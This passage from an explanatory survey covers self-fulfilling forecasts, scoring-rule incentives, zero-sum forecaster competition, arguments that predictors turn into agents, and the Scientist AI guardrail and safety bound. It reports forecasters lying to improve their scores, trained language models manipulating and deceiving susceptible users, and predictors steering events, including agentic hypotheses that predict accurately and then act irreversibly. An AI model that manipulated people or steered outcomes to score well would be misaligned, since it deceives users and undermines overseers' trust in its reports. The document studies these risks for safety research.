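Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper bound on the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probability. For squared error and two outcomes, the gap is at most the slope times the forecast's distance from 0.5. With a slope of 0.4, it can therefore be as large as 20 percentage points. This happens when the fixed point is two thirds, where the best-scoring forecast is 100% and the event then happens 80% of the time. For surprise, their bound works out to about 9 points at the same slope.

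For two outcomes and any limit on the slope of the response function, some proper scoring rule can in theory keep the best forecast as close to the actual probability as we like. But every such rule penalizes the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. This is like paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness.

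To see how large the errors typically are, they generated 1,000 random linear response functions with five possible outcomes and found the forecast with the best squared-error score for each. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the average distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 0.10, and in a quarter of runs it was above 0.138. The position of the fixed point affected this distance more than the strength of the forecaster's influence did. These functions are artificial, so the results don't measure how much a real forecaster would distort its reports, but large distortions don't seem to require a specially designed case.

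Even a forecaster that could report only fixed points would have a reason to choose between them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose forecast affects whether a bank suffers a run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Here is how some forecasts score under their response function:

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.078 |
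| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | **0.054** |

Among the honest forecasts, 0.10 and 0.90 tie, although 0.10 leaves the bank fairly safe and 0.90 nearly destroys it. If the newspaper can also publish dishonest forecasts, it scores best by announcing that a run is certain.

### Training that leads to fixed points

The alternative is to keep the same score but change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods that hold the outcome's probability fixed while improving the forecast, then let the outcome respond before the next improvement. Retraining is one such method.

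Another is ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps that reduce its loss. Suppose the critic currently announces 0.6, so the first restaurant's chance is 0.58. The usual training step treats the outcome as independent of the forecast. On average it lowers the forecast, because 0.6 is slightly too high. A step that also accounted for the forecast's effect on the restaurant would raise the forecast, because a higher one makes survival more predictable. Repeating the first kind of step leads to 0.5 and repeating the second leads to 1, even though both use the same score.

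A system that tries different forecasts and learns which score best also reaches the optimum, because its records include the effects of each forecast. So the training method matters as much as the scoring rule, though selecting between trained models could bring the incentive back.

Prediction markets come close to fixed points if each trader has little influence on the price. Such traders have little to gain from steering the outcome and profit mainly by correcting pricing errors.

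None of these methods selects for a good fixed point. Where a forecaster ends up depends on where it started and how it learned, as with the newspaper that kept correcting its forecasts about the three depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues think such a forecaster is still safer than an oracle that picks outcomes for their predictability. They suggest using it only where there is a single fixed point and that point is desirable.

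### Asking what would follow from each response

A forecast usually affects the world because people act on it. They could ask what would happen under each action they might take, instead of what will happen. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give the example of a simplified epidemic in which no single probability of many infections can be right. If forecasters put that probability above one half, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise, the government does nothing and there are many.

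One conditional forecast is that infections will be high without social distancing and low with it. This stays correct whichever policy the government chooses. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only what affects what, and not how strongly, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed if and only if the forecast gives no further information about the outcome once we fix the action. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, for example, conditioning on the government's policy would not be enough.

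Conditional forecasts bring back the incentive problem in another form, because the forecaster can influence which action people take. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives an example from Abram Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets. In a medical version, drug A cures half of patients and drug B cures a quarter. A patient will take whichever drug the forecaster rates higher, and the forecaster is scored on how much the result surprises it.

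If the forecaster is honest, the patient takes A and the average surprise is 0.69 nats. If the forecaster falsely says that A cures only 20% of patients, the patient takes B, so nobody discovers the lie about A. The forecaster was honest about B, whose results are more predictable because it usually fails, so the average surprise is only 0.56 nats.

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will be honest about the best action.

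Both of the earlier ways around this result have drawbacks. The decision maker can choose at random, giving every action some chance, so that any lie might be exposed. But few people would agree to take a terrible action now and then to keep a forecaster honest. The decision maker can instead reward the forecaster according to how good the outcome is. This requires a numerical measure of what the decision maker wants, which is often the hardest thing to provide.

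### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The scores add up to zero. If an action makes the result easier to predict, it helps all honest forecasters equally, so the benefit cancels out.

Suppose two forecasters both claim that drug A cures 20% of patients and are honest about drug B. The patient takes B, and both score zero. Now suppose one of them switches to the honest figure of 50% for A. If the patient goes by the more favourable report for each drug, the patient will take A. The honest forecaster's average surprise will be 0.69 nats and the other's 0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 nats. If both are honest and one switches to claiming 20% for A, the patient still takes A and the liar loses 0.22 nats.

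Hudson proves that this works for two or more forecasters. In every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own reports, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters report honestly on that action. Among scoring rules that give no outcome, action or forecaster special treatment, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

A forecaster has less incentive to be honest about actions that won't be taken, because those forecasts aren't scored. It can say that a drug the patient won't take cures 5% of patients when the truth is 10%, without lowering its score. Choosing at random among a few acceptable actions gives the forecaster a reason to be honest about all of them, without risking the terrible ones.

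The questions also have to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but not about each dish, so the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders. Listing every dish at every restaurant could create a huge number of options, but the professor can keep splitting them in half and asking which half to choose from. A thousand options take only ten rounds, and Hudson proves that forecasters still have no reason to lie.

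The main theorem makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Forecasters with different information will make different honest mistakes, so a decision maker who always trusts the most favourable report will tend to pick actions that someone has overrated. Averaging the reports reduces this problem, but with three or more forecasters, Hudson's proof for simple averaging covers only equilibria in which no group of forecasters can gain by changing their reports together.

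Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured actions with higher predicted value. The training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Their accuracy about actions in general improved at first but then became much worse, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decisions kept getting better.

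A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training each model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the decision. Training with two slightly different predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly, perhaps because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The results are encouraging, but much of the benefit came from no longer rewarding models for influencing the decision, and trainers who control every step of training can do that without competition.

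Boeken and colleagues propose two other repairs. The first rewards the forecaster according to the decision maker's utility plus a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy, so someone must still specify what the decision maker wants. The second scores only an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the actual probability. In the first restaurant table, this would remove the uncertainty column. The honest forecast would then have the best score, 0, compared with 0.01 for the extreme ones.

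The gap is hard to estimate because a single outcome is weak evidence of its probability. If the critic gave the same forecast for two similar restaurants whose fates were independent, the product of the two errors would on average equal the squared gap. This method doesn't work for a bank run that can happen only once, because there is no second outcome to use.

### When the forecasts are about people

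Lenders use automated scores to predict who will default. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale warned in 2014 that these scores can end up "creating the financial distress they claim merely to indicate." King and Mertens (2023) quote this warning in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* and ask what is wrong with such predictions apart from the harm they do.

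Suppose some borrowers have a 10% chance of default at the ordinary interest rate and a 20% chance at a high one. The bank charges the high rate to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. If its model predicts 20%, they pay the high rate and 20% of them default. If it predicts 10%, they pay the ordinary rate and 10% default. The bank could make each prediction about one of two identical groups, and both would be accurate.

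For these borrowers, the lower prediction has the lower average squared error, 0.09 compared with 0.16. But suppose another group has a 50% chance of default at the ordinary rate and an 80% chance at the high one. Predicting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25 and predicting 80% gives 0.16, so the bank's accuracy improves if it makes these borrowers more likely to default.

King and Mertens trace most self-fulfilling predictions to what they call a process mistake, which the depositors in Merton's bank run also make. A lender makes this mistake when it treats credit risk as a fact about the borrower and overlooks its own part in creating it. Normally a mistake eventually produces a wrong prediction, which prompts someone to investigate, but a self-fulfilling prediction comes true, so the mistake stays hidden.

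In their example, police captains receive predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places, where they record more crime, so the predictions look good. Another changes which officers go there but not how many, and soon notices that the predictions are useless. A third sends officers away from the predicted places, sees less recorded crime there, and also learns that something is wrong. The first captain has the least reason to doubt the figures, despite having done the most to distort them.

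Perdomo reaches a similar conclusion mathematically in his 2025 paper. When a forecast fully matches the outcomes it produces, those outcomes look the same as they would if the forecaster were very good and had no influence. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't distinguish the two cases, however much data there is.

It is also hard to hold anyone responsible, because the model's builders can say they only made a prediction and its users can say they only relied on one. King and Mertens criticise business advice to keep statisticians apart from the managers who act on their predictions, because this makes it less likely that anyone will notice the loop.

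Predictions can be dangerous even without the process mistake. Doctors may withdraw life support because they predict that a patient in a coma will not recover. They know that this will lead to the patient's death, so they aren't confused about their influence, but they will never find out if the prediction was wrong.

Conditional forecasts would help the lender see whether a high rate makes default more likely. A model might predict a 10% risk of default at the ordinary rate and 20% at the high rate. These forecasts would not account for applicants who change their behaviour to improve their scores. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this behaviour with real credit data, letting applicants alter features such as their number of open credit lines without changing their likelihood of default.

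A lender's predictions can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which higher interest rates drive away mainly the safer borrowers. The chance of default at any given risk score stays the same, but the mix of borrowers changes. The lender's formula is too simple to match the true risk at every score, so the best-fitting version depends on who is left. A formula that could match it would not need to change. The paper develops ways to estimate the stable point that retraining is heading toward, but this estimate doesn't show whether borrowers would be better off there.

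Detecting a self-fulfilling score requires not acting on it in some cases, and King and Mertens point to controlled studies as a way to do this. In the lending example, the bank could offer the ordinary rate to a random sample of people whose predicted risk was 20%. If only 10% of them defaulted, the bank would learn that its high rate caused half of the defaults in that group. The test would cost the bank some interest. The equivalent test for coma patients would mean keeping some on life support against their doctors' judgement, and possibly against their families' wishes.

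## Arguments that a predictor becomes an agent

Steering events can improve a forecaster's accuracy score, but a system built only to predict won't necessarily respond to that incentive. There are several arguments for how it might come to act as if it had a goal. They rely on different mechanisms, so a safeguard against one mechanism may not stop another.

Many of these arguments appear in the discussion around *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story Abram Demski published in 2019 about a machine that answers questions about the future. The machine learns by something like gradient descent, and nobody has programmed a goal into it. Demski later listed ways it could go wrong. It might drift into self-fulfilling predictions by accident, choose them because they lower its error on the question at hand, or accept more error now to make later questions easier. Drifting requires no goal, but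 we would expect the last behavior from an agent with a plan.

### Keeping the predictors that were right

Suppose a company runs many forecasting models and replaces some of them from time to time:

1. The models differ slightly in how their forecasts influence people.
2. Some of this influence makes the forecasts more accurate.
3. The company keeps and copies the models whose forecasts came true.
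4. So models that make their own forecasts come true become more common, even if no model plans this and nobody at the company wants it.

For example, suppose 1% of the models steer people by wording forecasts in a way that leads people to fulfil them. These models are right 90% of the time and the others 80%. If the company copies each model in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of steering models to others grows by 12.5% a round, and after 39 rounds half of all the models steer. A model that was right 90% of the time through better forecasting would spread just as fast, because the copying depends only on the success rate.

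*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the first tests of whether a training method responds to this kind of incentive. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. The algorithm has an incentive to cause such a change if the change would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm learns as though it weren't there, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

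In the simplest test, a model forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best forecast for each, taken alone, is zero. But if the model forecasts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. Suppose both normally have a variance of 1. Honest forecasts of zero then have a total expected squared error of 2 per step. A model that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number and eliminates its error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

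Another test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. These are its rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now, but cooperating raises the next reward by a full point. The training method counted only the immediate reward, so an agent that learned as intended would defect.

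With ordinary training, the models almost never exploited the hidden incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this addition, models in large populations often distorted their forecasts or cooperated with their future selves. Each model still learned only from its immediate results, but the selection step favoured models whose earlier behaviour had made their later tasks easier.

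This happened even when selection followed every step, before the benefit of cooperating at that step could arrive. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a model that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which raises its current reward. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can produce the same error without any selection between models. If the previous move were a coin toss, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5. But if the agent nearly always repeats its last move, defecting averages about −0.5 and cooperating about 0. In three runs out of five, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because its present move was evidence about its previous one, its value estimates reflected conditioning on a move rather than intervening to choose it.

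Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the models between copies of the environment so that one model's investment benefits the next model to arrive. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, but small populations with frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site. The site's recommender predicted which articles users would click on, and showing users an article increased their interest in its topic. Users who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than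 60% accurate.

These experiments show that a training method can change what a system does even if the score stays the same. They provide little evidence about how strong the effect is on real news sites, because Krueger and colleagues built the recommender's influence on users into the simulation.

Later work has found related behaviour in language models. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The training openly rewarded influence over users, so the result is evidence of how well models exploit an incentive, not of whether they will act on a hidden one. *Actions Have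 Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether the prediction a person receives changes that person's outcome.

The selection argument's clear weak point is that it needs results from after deployment to affect which models survive. Lukas Finnveden and John Maxwell argued about this in 2019 and found that they had been imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell was thinking of a model that learns from fixed records, so its predictions can't change the answers it is graded on. Finnveden was thinking of one that makes live predictions and learns from what happens next, and he expected it to end up looking for fixed points. He added that developers might train a model this way while believing they were doing ordinary training. The results on scoring rules suggest a worse outcome, because trial and error leads to the best-scoring forecast, which usually isn't a fixed point.

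### Searching for the answer that will score best

A finished model that never trains again could still steer events if it chose its answers in a certain way:

1. To answer a question, the predictor compares many possible answers.
2. It ranks them by the accuracy score it expects each to receive.
3. Its world model is good enough to forecast how people will react to each answer.
4. So it prefers answers that make the outcome easy to predict, whatever else they do.

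Such a predictor would announce 0 or 1 in the restaurant critic's place. Hudson points out that a predictor might search like this because someone designed it to or it learned to. A model that had learned only from historical records might also start to search this way once it was in use and its inputs indicated that it could influence events.

The best-known objection is by John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He calls today's learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists", after the philosophical view that separates the mind from the physical world. An algorithm trained on data about itself looks for patterns in them as it would in any other data. The Predict-O-Matic's world model may therefore contain a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but the predictor treats this machine like any other object, such as a toaster.

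Maxwell illustrates the missing step with a stock analyst who thinks that Acme's shares will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overpriced. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argues that this check is an extra procedure that plain forecasting doesn't include. He also argues that a predictor can't use its answer as an input while still working it out. Demski replied that a predictor might still have good guesses about what it is going to say.

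Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, thought that training would remove the dualism. If the data contain enough about the predictor, it has to model itself, and it then holds the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world. Machine learning favours simple models, and using the same machinery for both would make the model simpler. Maxwell answered that a predictor can reuse machinery without recognising itself, just as someone can expect every stapler in an office to work the same way without thinking they are all the same stapler.

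Hubinger and Maxwell didn't reach agreement. Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that an advanced predictor would be good at forecasting its own answers, but that supports only the third premise. The predictor would also have to rank its answers by expected score, and knowing what it will say doesn't give it a reason to do that. Maxwell's reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that every capable predictor will steer. It is weaker as a guarantee that a particular predictor won't, because it depends on what the model has learned to do internally, which its developers may not know.

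### Loops through a trusted predictor

Maxwell went on to describe a problem that his dualist predictor would still have. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, supports the following argument:

1. The predictor's world model contains some forecaster whose predictions nearly always come true.
2. People will act on what that forecaster says.
3. The predictor builds its own forecast like a story, revising the parts until they are consistent.
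4. So it revises what the trusted forecaster says and what happens next until they match, and settles on a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The trusted forecaster could be the predictor itself, under a description it doesn't recognise, or a different machine on the same table.

Suppose a trusted forecaster will be asked whether a weak bank will fail, and a predictor assigns equal probability to the answers "fail" and "survive". If the forecaster says "fail", the bank will fail with probability 0.9. If it says "survive", the bank will survive with probability 0.3. The predictor then assumes that the forecast comes true, and discards every story in which it doesn't. The remaining stories have a weight of 0.45 for "fail" and 0.15 for "survive", so the probability that the forecaster will say "fail" rises from 50% to 75%. This is the same calculation the robot at the river made when it assumed that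 it had arrived. Assuming that the forecast comes true favours whichever forecast is most likely to fulfil itself.

Maxwell admits that this won't always happen, since fixing one part of a story can make another part less plausible. But consistent stories are among the most plausible, so a good search will tend to find them.

A predictor that simulates itself can end up making the same forecasts as one that is repeatedly retrained. The simulated copy simulates another copy, and so on until a copy runs out of computing power. Each layer above it then forecasts what will happen once people have heard the forecast from the layer below. In the restaurant example, ten layers would turn a forecast of 1 into 0.55, just as ten rounds of retraining did. People can also produce this sequence of forecasts by asking the same question repeatedly, if the predictor learns its previous answer each time.

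In a comment on Maxwell's first post, Vanessa Kosoy showed that even a very simple predictor can come to act like an agent. Suppose a machine answers either A or B at random, in proportion to how often it expects each to happen. When it answers A, A happens 99% of the time. When it answers B, B always happens. If it answers B half the time, B will happen 50.5% of the time. Each time the machine adjusts its answers to match the latest frequencies, the share of A shrinks by 1%, so it halves about every 69 adjustments. Eventually the machine always answers B, although it has no preference for B and no model of how its answers affect the outcome.

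A machine that drifts in this way can do harm, but it isn't pursuing anything. The commenter Bunthut, who won Maxwell's prize for explaining what could go wrong, described a loop that looks more like a goal. Suppose the machine's rough model of itself is that the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully they protect the records, which depends on what the box tells them. People who can't rely on digital records use more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the model implies that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Because that probability is self-fulfilling, it is a correct answer, and the machine gives it. The machine then behaves as its model of itself predicted, although the model was false before the machine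 adopted it.

Bunthut doesn't explain where the paperclip model would come from. Data from before the machine's first forecast couldn't favour the paperclip model over one with staples instead, or over one with no goal. The argument shows that if a machine did adopt such a model, the machine's later record would appear to confirm the model.

Maxwell's remedy was to ask the machine what would happen if everybody ignored it and any other trusted forecaster, and then to ask about particular actions. Bunthut saw a problem with this too. If people would take an action mainly because of the machine's prediction, then supposing that they take it gives evidence about what the machine predicted. Bunthut suggested asking only about actions that people will take immediately, before they can learn anything new.

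### Hypotheses that are agents

In the same comment, Kosoy raised a different possibility, in which the agent is one of the hypotheses the predictor uses:

1. A powerful predictor weighs a huge number of hypotheses by how well they have predicted so far.
2. Some of these hypotheses describe intelligent agents with goals of their own.
3. Such an agent could predict accurately until its hypothesis had a high weight, and then make a prediction designed to have irreversible effects.
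4. If that prediction is false, the hypothesis loses its weight too late. If it is self-fulfilling, the hypothesis gains even more.

Kosoy also gives a reason to expect such hypotheses. A sufficiently powerful predictor may consider the hypothesis that its data come from a simulation run by someone else. Whoever runs the simulation could then influence the predictor by choosing what happens in it, an idea Kosoy credits to Paul Christiano.

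The argument works only if the agent's hypothesis gains a high weight, and accurate predictions alone don't ensure that. Suppose it starts with a millionth of the weight of an honest hypothesis that predicts equally well. Each correct prediction helps both equally, so the ratio doesn't change. If the predictor averages over its hypotheses, the agent can change a forecast by at most about one part in a million. But if the predictor picks one hypothesis at random for each answer, as in Kosoy's simple model, the agent has a 63% chance of giving at least one of the next million answers. A simulation hypothesis would be more dangerous if it started with a higher weight, and nobody can reliably calculate its starting weight.

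### The disinterested predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed case that a powerful predictor need not become an agent. It concerns the predictor at the centre of Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the design as a response to the danger that AI systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes will acquire goals nobody intended. A predictor is "disinterested" if its training gives it no incentive to make predictions that bring about one outcome rather than another.

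The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. Before training, another process labels measurements and proven theorems as facts, but labels most text only as a record that someone said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society wrote that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², and the predictor would have to judge separately whether this is true. This is meant to make the predictor explain people's words instead of imitating them, because a system that imitates people can also imitate their goals.

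Consequence-invariant training answers the selection argument. It requires that the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model never reward or penalise a predictor for what its deployed predictions cause. The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training can penalise it for wrongly forecasting that an announcement will cause a bank run, but can't reward it for causing one. People who later observe the effects of its predictions can add those observations only to the data for a new training run.

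Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. They consider relabelling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike.

In their example, a number moves one step left or right, and any forecast between 25% and 75% for "right" makes itself true. The prior is symmetric between left and right, so if a consequence-invariant predictor forecasts "right" with probability 70% when the number is at 3, it must forecast "left" with probability 70% at −3. It therefore can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, but it could push the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

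The predictor in this example is itself invariant, but the design requires only that the training process be invariant. A training run could still produce a predictor that steers towards 5, as long as the mirrored starting point would have been equally likely to produce one that steers towards −5. Symmetric training removes the systematic push towards a particular outcome, but the design needs a separate argument that accidental steering is rare.

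### Deployed predictions and the choice of fixed points

To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, Bengio and colleagues treat every deployed prediction as an intervention. If the predictor supposes that the system announces a 90% chance of a bank run, it can change its forecast of what depositors will do next, but not its belief about whether the bank was sound yesterday. This prevents self-delusion, in which a model treats its own choices as evidence. The training signal also can't flow back through the announcement to the predictor.

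The system then looks for a fixed point to announce. In the example with three depositors, 0, 0.5 and 1 all qualify. Separate code, not the predictor, chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. For example, it could pick the number with the lowest predicted harm, which here would presumably be 0. If no number qualifies, the code can announce one that is close to being a fixed point. FixDT makes a similar choice, but within the agent's own beliefs.

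This directly answers the arguments about search and loops, because it puts the choice of a self-fulfilling prediction where people can inspect it. The system as a whole still chooses between futures and relies on the predictor's estimates of harm to do so.

The same code contains a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event, and the guardrail compares the event's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) if the system answers with the log-odds if it stays silent. If answering would raise the log-odds by at least some threshold, the system stays silent.

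Answers that each pass the risk threshold can together create an unacceptable risk. Suppose the harm has a probability of one in a thousand, and the threshold for an increase in its log-odds is 0.1. An answer that raises the log-odds by 0.09 passes, and increases the probability to only 1.09 in a thousand. But if the effects of a hundred such answers add up, the probability reaches 89%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that a real system would need something like a risk budget for the whole deployment.

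### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if nothing in training rewards steering, a run could still end with a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem states that at every step of training,

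probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors refer to bands of predictors with similar training loss, meaning a similar overall distance from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the model's parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

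The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous shares in the different bands. Each band starts with a dangerous share of at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so the average can't exceed R_shell × C_bad.

The theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. Consequence-invariance isn't used in the proof, but it is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, because it means that no training signal points towards the dangerous predictors. The wider safety argument also needs a small R_shell, a neutral prior, neutral data, and an honest posterior that is safe behind the guardrail. If the last condition holds, a simpler fallback result shows, without involving C_bad, that the predictor approaches the honest posterior as computation increases, and so becomes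 safe in the limit.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likewise says that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

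### Where a critic would press

The most doubtful assumption in that calculation is that errors are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorem doesn't require this. A single flaw, such as a failure to recognise slow emotional manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 10,000 had that flaw, the share of dangerous predictors would be at least 10⁻⁴.

A formula in the paper's appendix gives an upper bound on the share of predictors that are dangerous, and the bound depends heavily on how many directions of deviation matter for the harm. Suppose the predictors in a band can deviate from the honest posterior in 1,000 independent directions, all equally likely, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least half of its squared deviation lies in directions that matter for the harm. If 10 directions matter, the dangerous share is below 10⁻³⁵⁰. If 400 matter, the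 formula guarantees only that the share is below about 1 in 27,000. According to the appendix, dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful directions coincide with those in which predictors vary most.

C_bad could also be enormous without any reward for consequences. Suppose that before training, only one predictor in 10¹² in some band works by internal planning, 1% of these planners are dangerous, and all the other predictors are safe. The dangerous share is then 10⁻¹⁴. If gradient descent finds planners much more easily than other predictors with the same loss, nearly every trained predictor in the band could be a planner. Training would then have multiplied the dangerous share by about 10¹², and the bound would be 1%. The argument about internal search can therefore still apply under consequence-invariant training.

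Bengio and colleagues expect such accidental connections to be limited, and suggest testing whether features that affect training, such as gradients, also predict danger among models with similar loss. They say such tests could show that a claimed value is too low but could not certify that a value is safe. R_shell would be especially hard to measure because networks with random parameters almost never predict well, so sampling them reveals little about the low-loss bands where a trained predictor ends up.

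The definition of danger also relies on the honest posterior's estimate of harm, so if the data don't reveal a hazard, a predictor that causes it won't count as dangerous. The paper also excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The design also doesn't fully solve the problem of undisclosed internal knowledge, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. One component must state its explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns a probability to each statement. This should expose a hidden plan if the plan appears in those statements. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold information it can't put into words, or contain an internal optimiser that gives coherent explanations while distorting answers about safety. They argue that predictors with such an optimiser would be rare, but that claim again depends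 on R_shell and C_bad.

The theorem covers only one predictor at a time. Several predictors that learned of one another's forecasts could move towards a fixed point together, as Maxwell described, even if each would be safe alone. A new training run may also learn from data that an earlier predictor helped to create, which could lead to a stable point that nobody chose. Developers may abandon designs whose forecasts did badly, and this would bring back selection by results unless the rules also covered the choice between designs.

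So far the proposal is mostly a set of requirements. The paper reports no experiments, provides no finished method for labelling the data, and describes its formal condition on training as hard to test from a model's behaviour. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* goes further and argues that the method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as an AI agent.

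That second criticism matters most when someone builds an agent on top of the predictor, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The surrounding code could search databases, run programs or propose actions, while the predictor only estimates the risks. Bengio and colleagues permit this if the code's goals are explicit and no feedback from its actions trains the predictor to steer the world. Developers will be tempted to use that feedback, because an agent that learns from its results is likely to be more useful. If they do, they can no longer rely on the theorem's safety case, and the selection argument applies again.

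## Language models that act out predictions about themselves

A language model is a predictor that many people already use as an agent. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in an enormous collection of text. To use it as an assistant, they give it a transcript in which a user has just asked an AI assistant for something, and the model predicts how the transcript continues. Software picks a token according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the transcript and repeats. The user reads the result as the assistant's reply, or a computer runs it as a command, so the assistant does what the model predicts an assistant would do.

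A language model that acts out predictions about itself is a working example of the design that acts on forecasts, in which a creature that predicts it will stay in bed stays there. Suppose a model predicts that an assistant that has made a mistake will admit it with probability 0.9 and hide it with probability 0.1. If the software samples from these probabilities, the assistant will hide about one mistake in ten, although nobody gave it the goal of hiding anything. If the software always picks the more likely continuation, the assistant will admit every mistake.

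### The missing loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compared language models with active inference agents and found them similar in most respects. Both have a model that can generate the inputs they are likely to receive, and both adjust it to reduce prediction error. For a language model, the training text serves as sensory input. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, setting and speaker. The model has to infer from context who is speaking, and "the assistant" is one of the possible speakers.

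Language models also act, because their outputs change the world. People carry out plans that a model wrote, other software runs on its output, and some of its text ends up on web pages. In 2023, models mostly lacked a tight feedback loop from these effects to their own learning. An animal sees the result of a movement at once, whereas developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and its training data reflected little of what the old one had caused.

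Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap in three ways, each creating a tighter feedback loop than the last. A model's outputs could end up in the next model's training text, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more self-aware, much as someone watching dozens of security-camera feeds could find the one they appear in by waving a hand. They also predicted that models would have a drive to change the world to fit their predictions.

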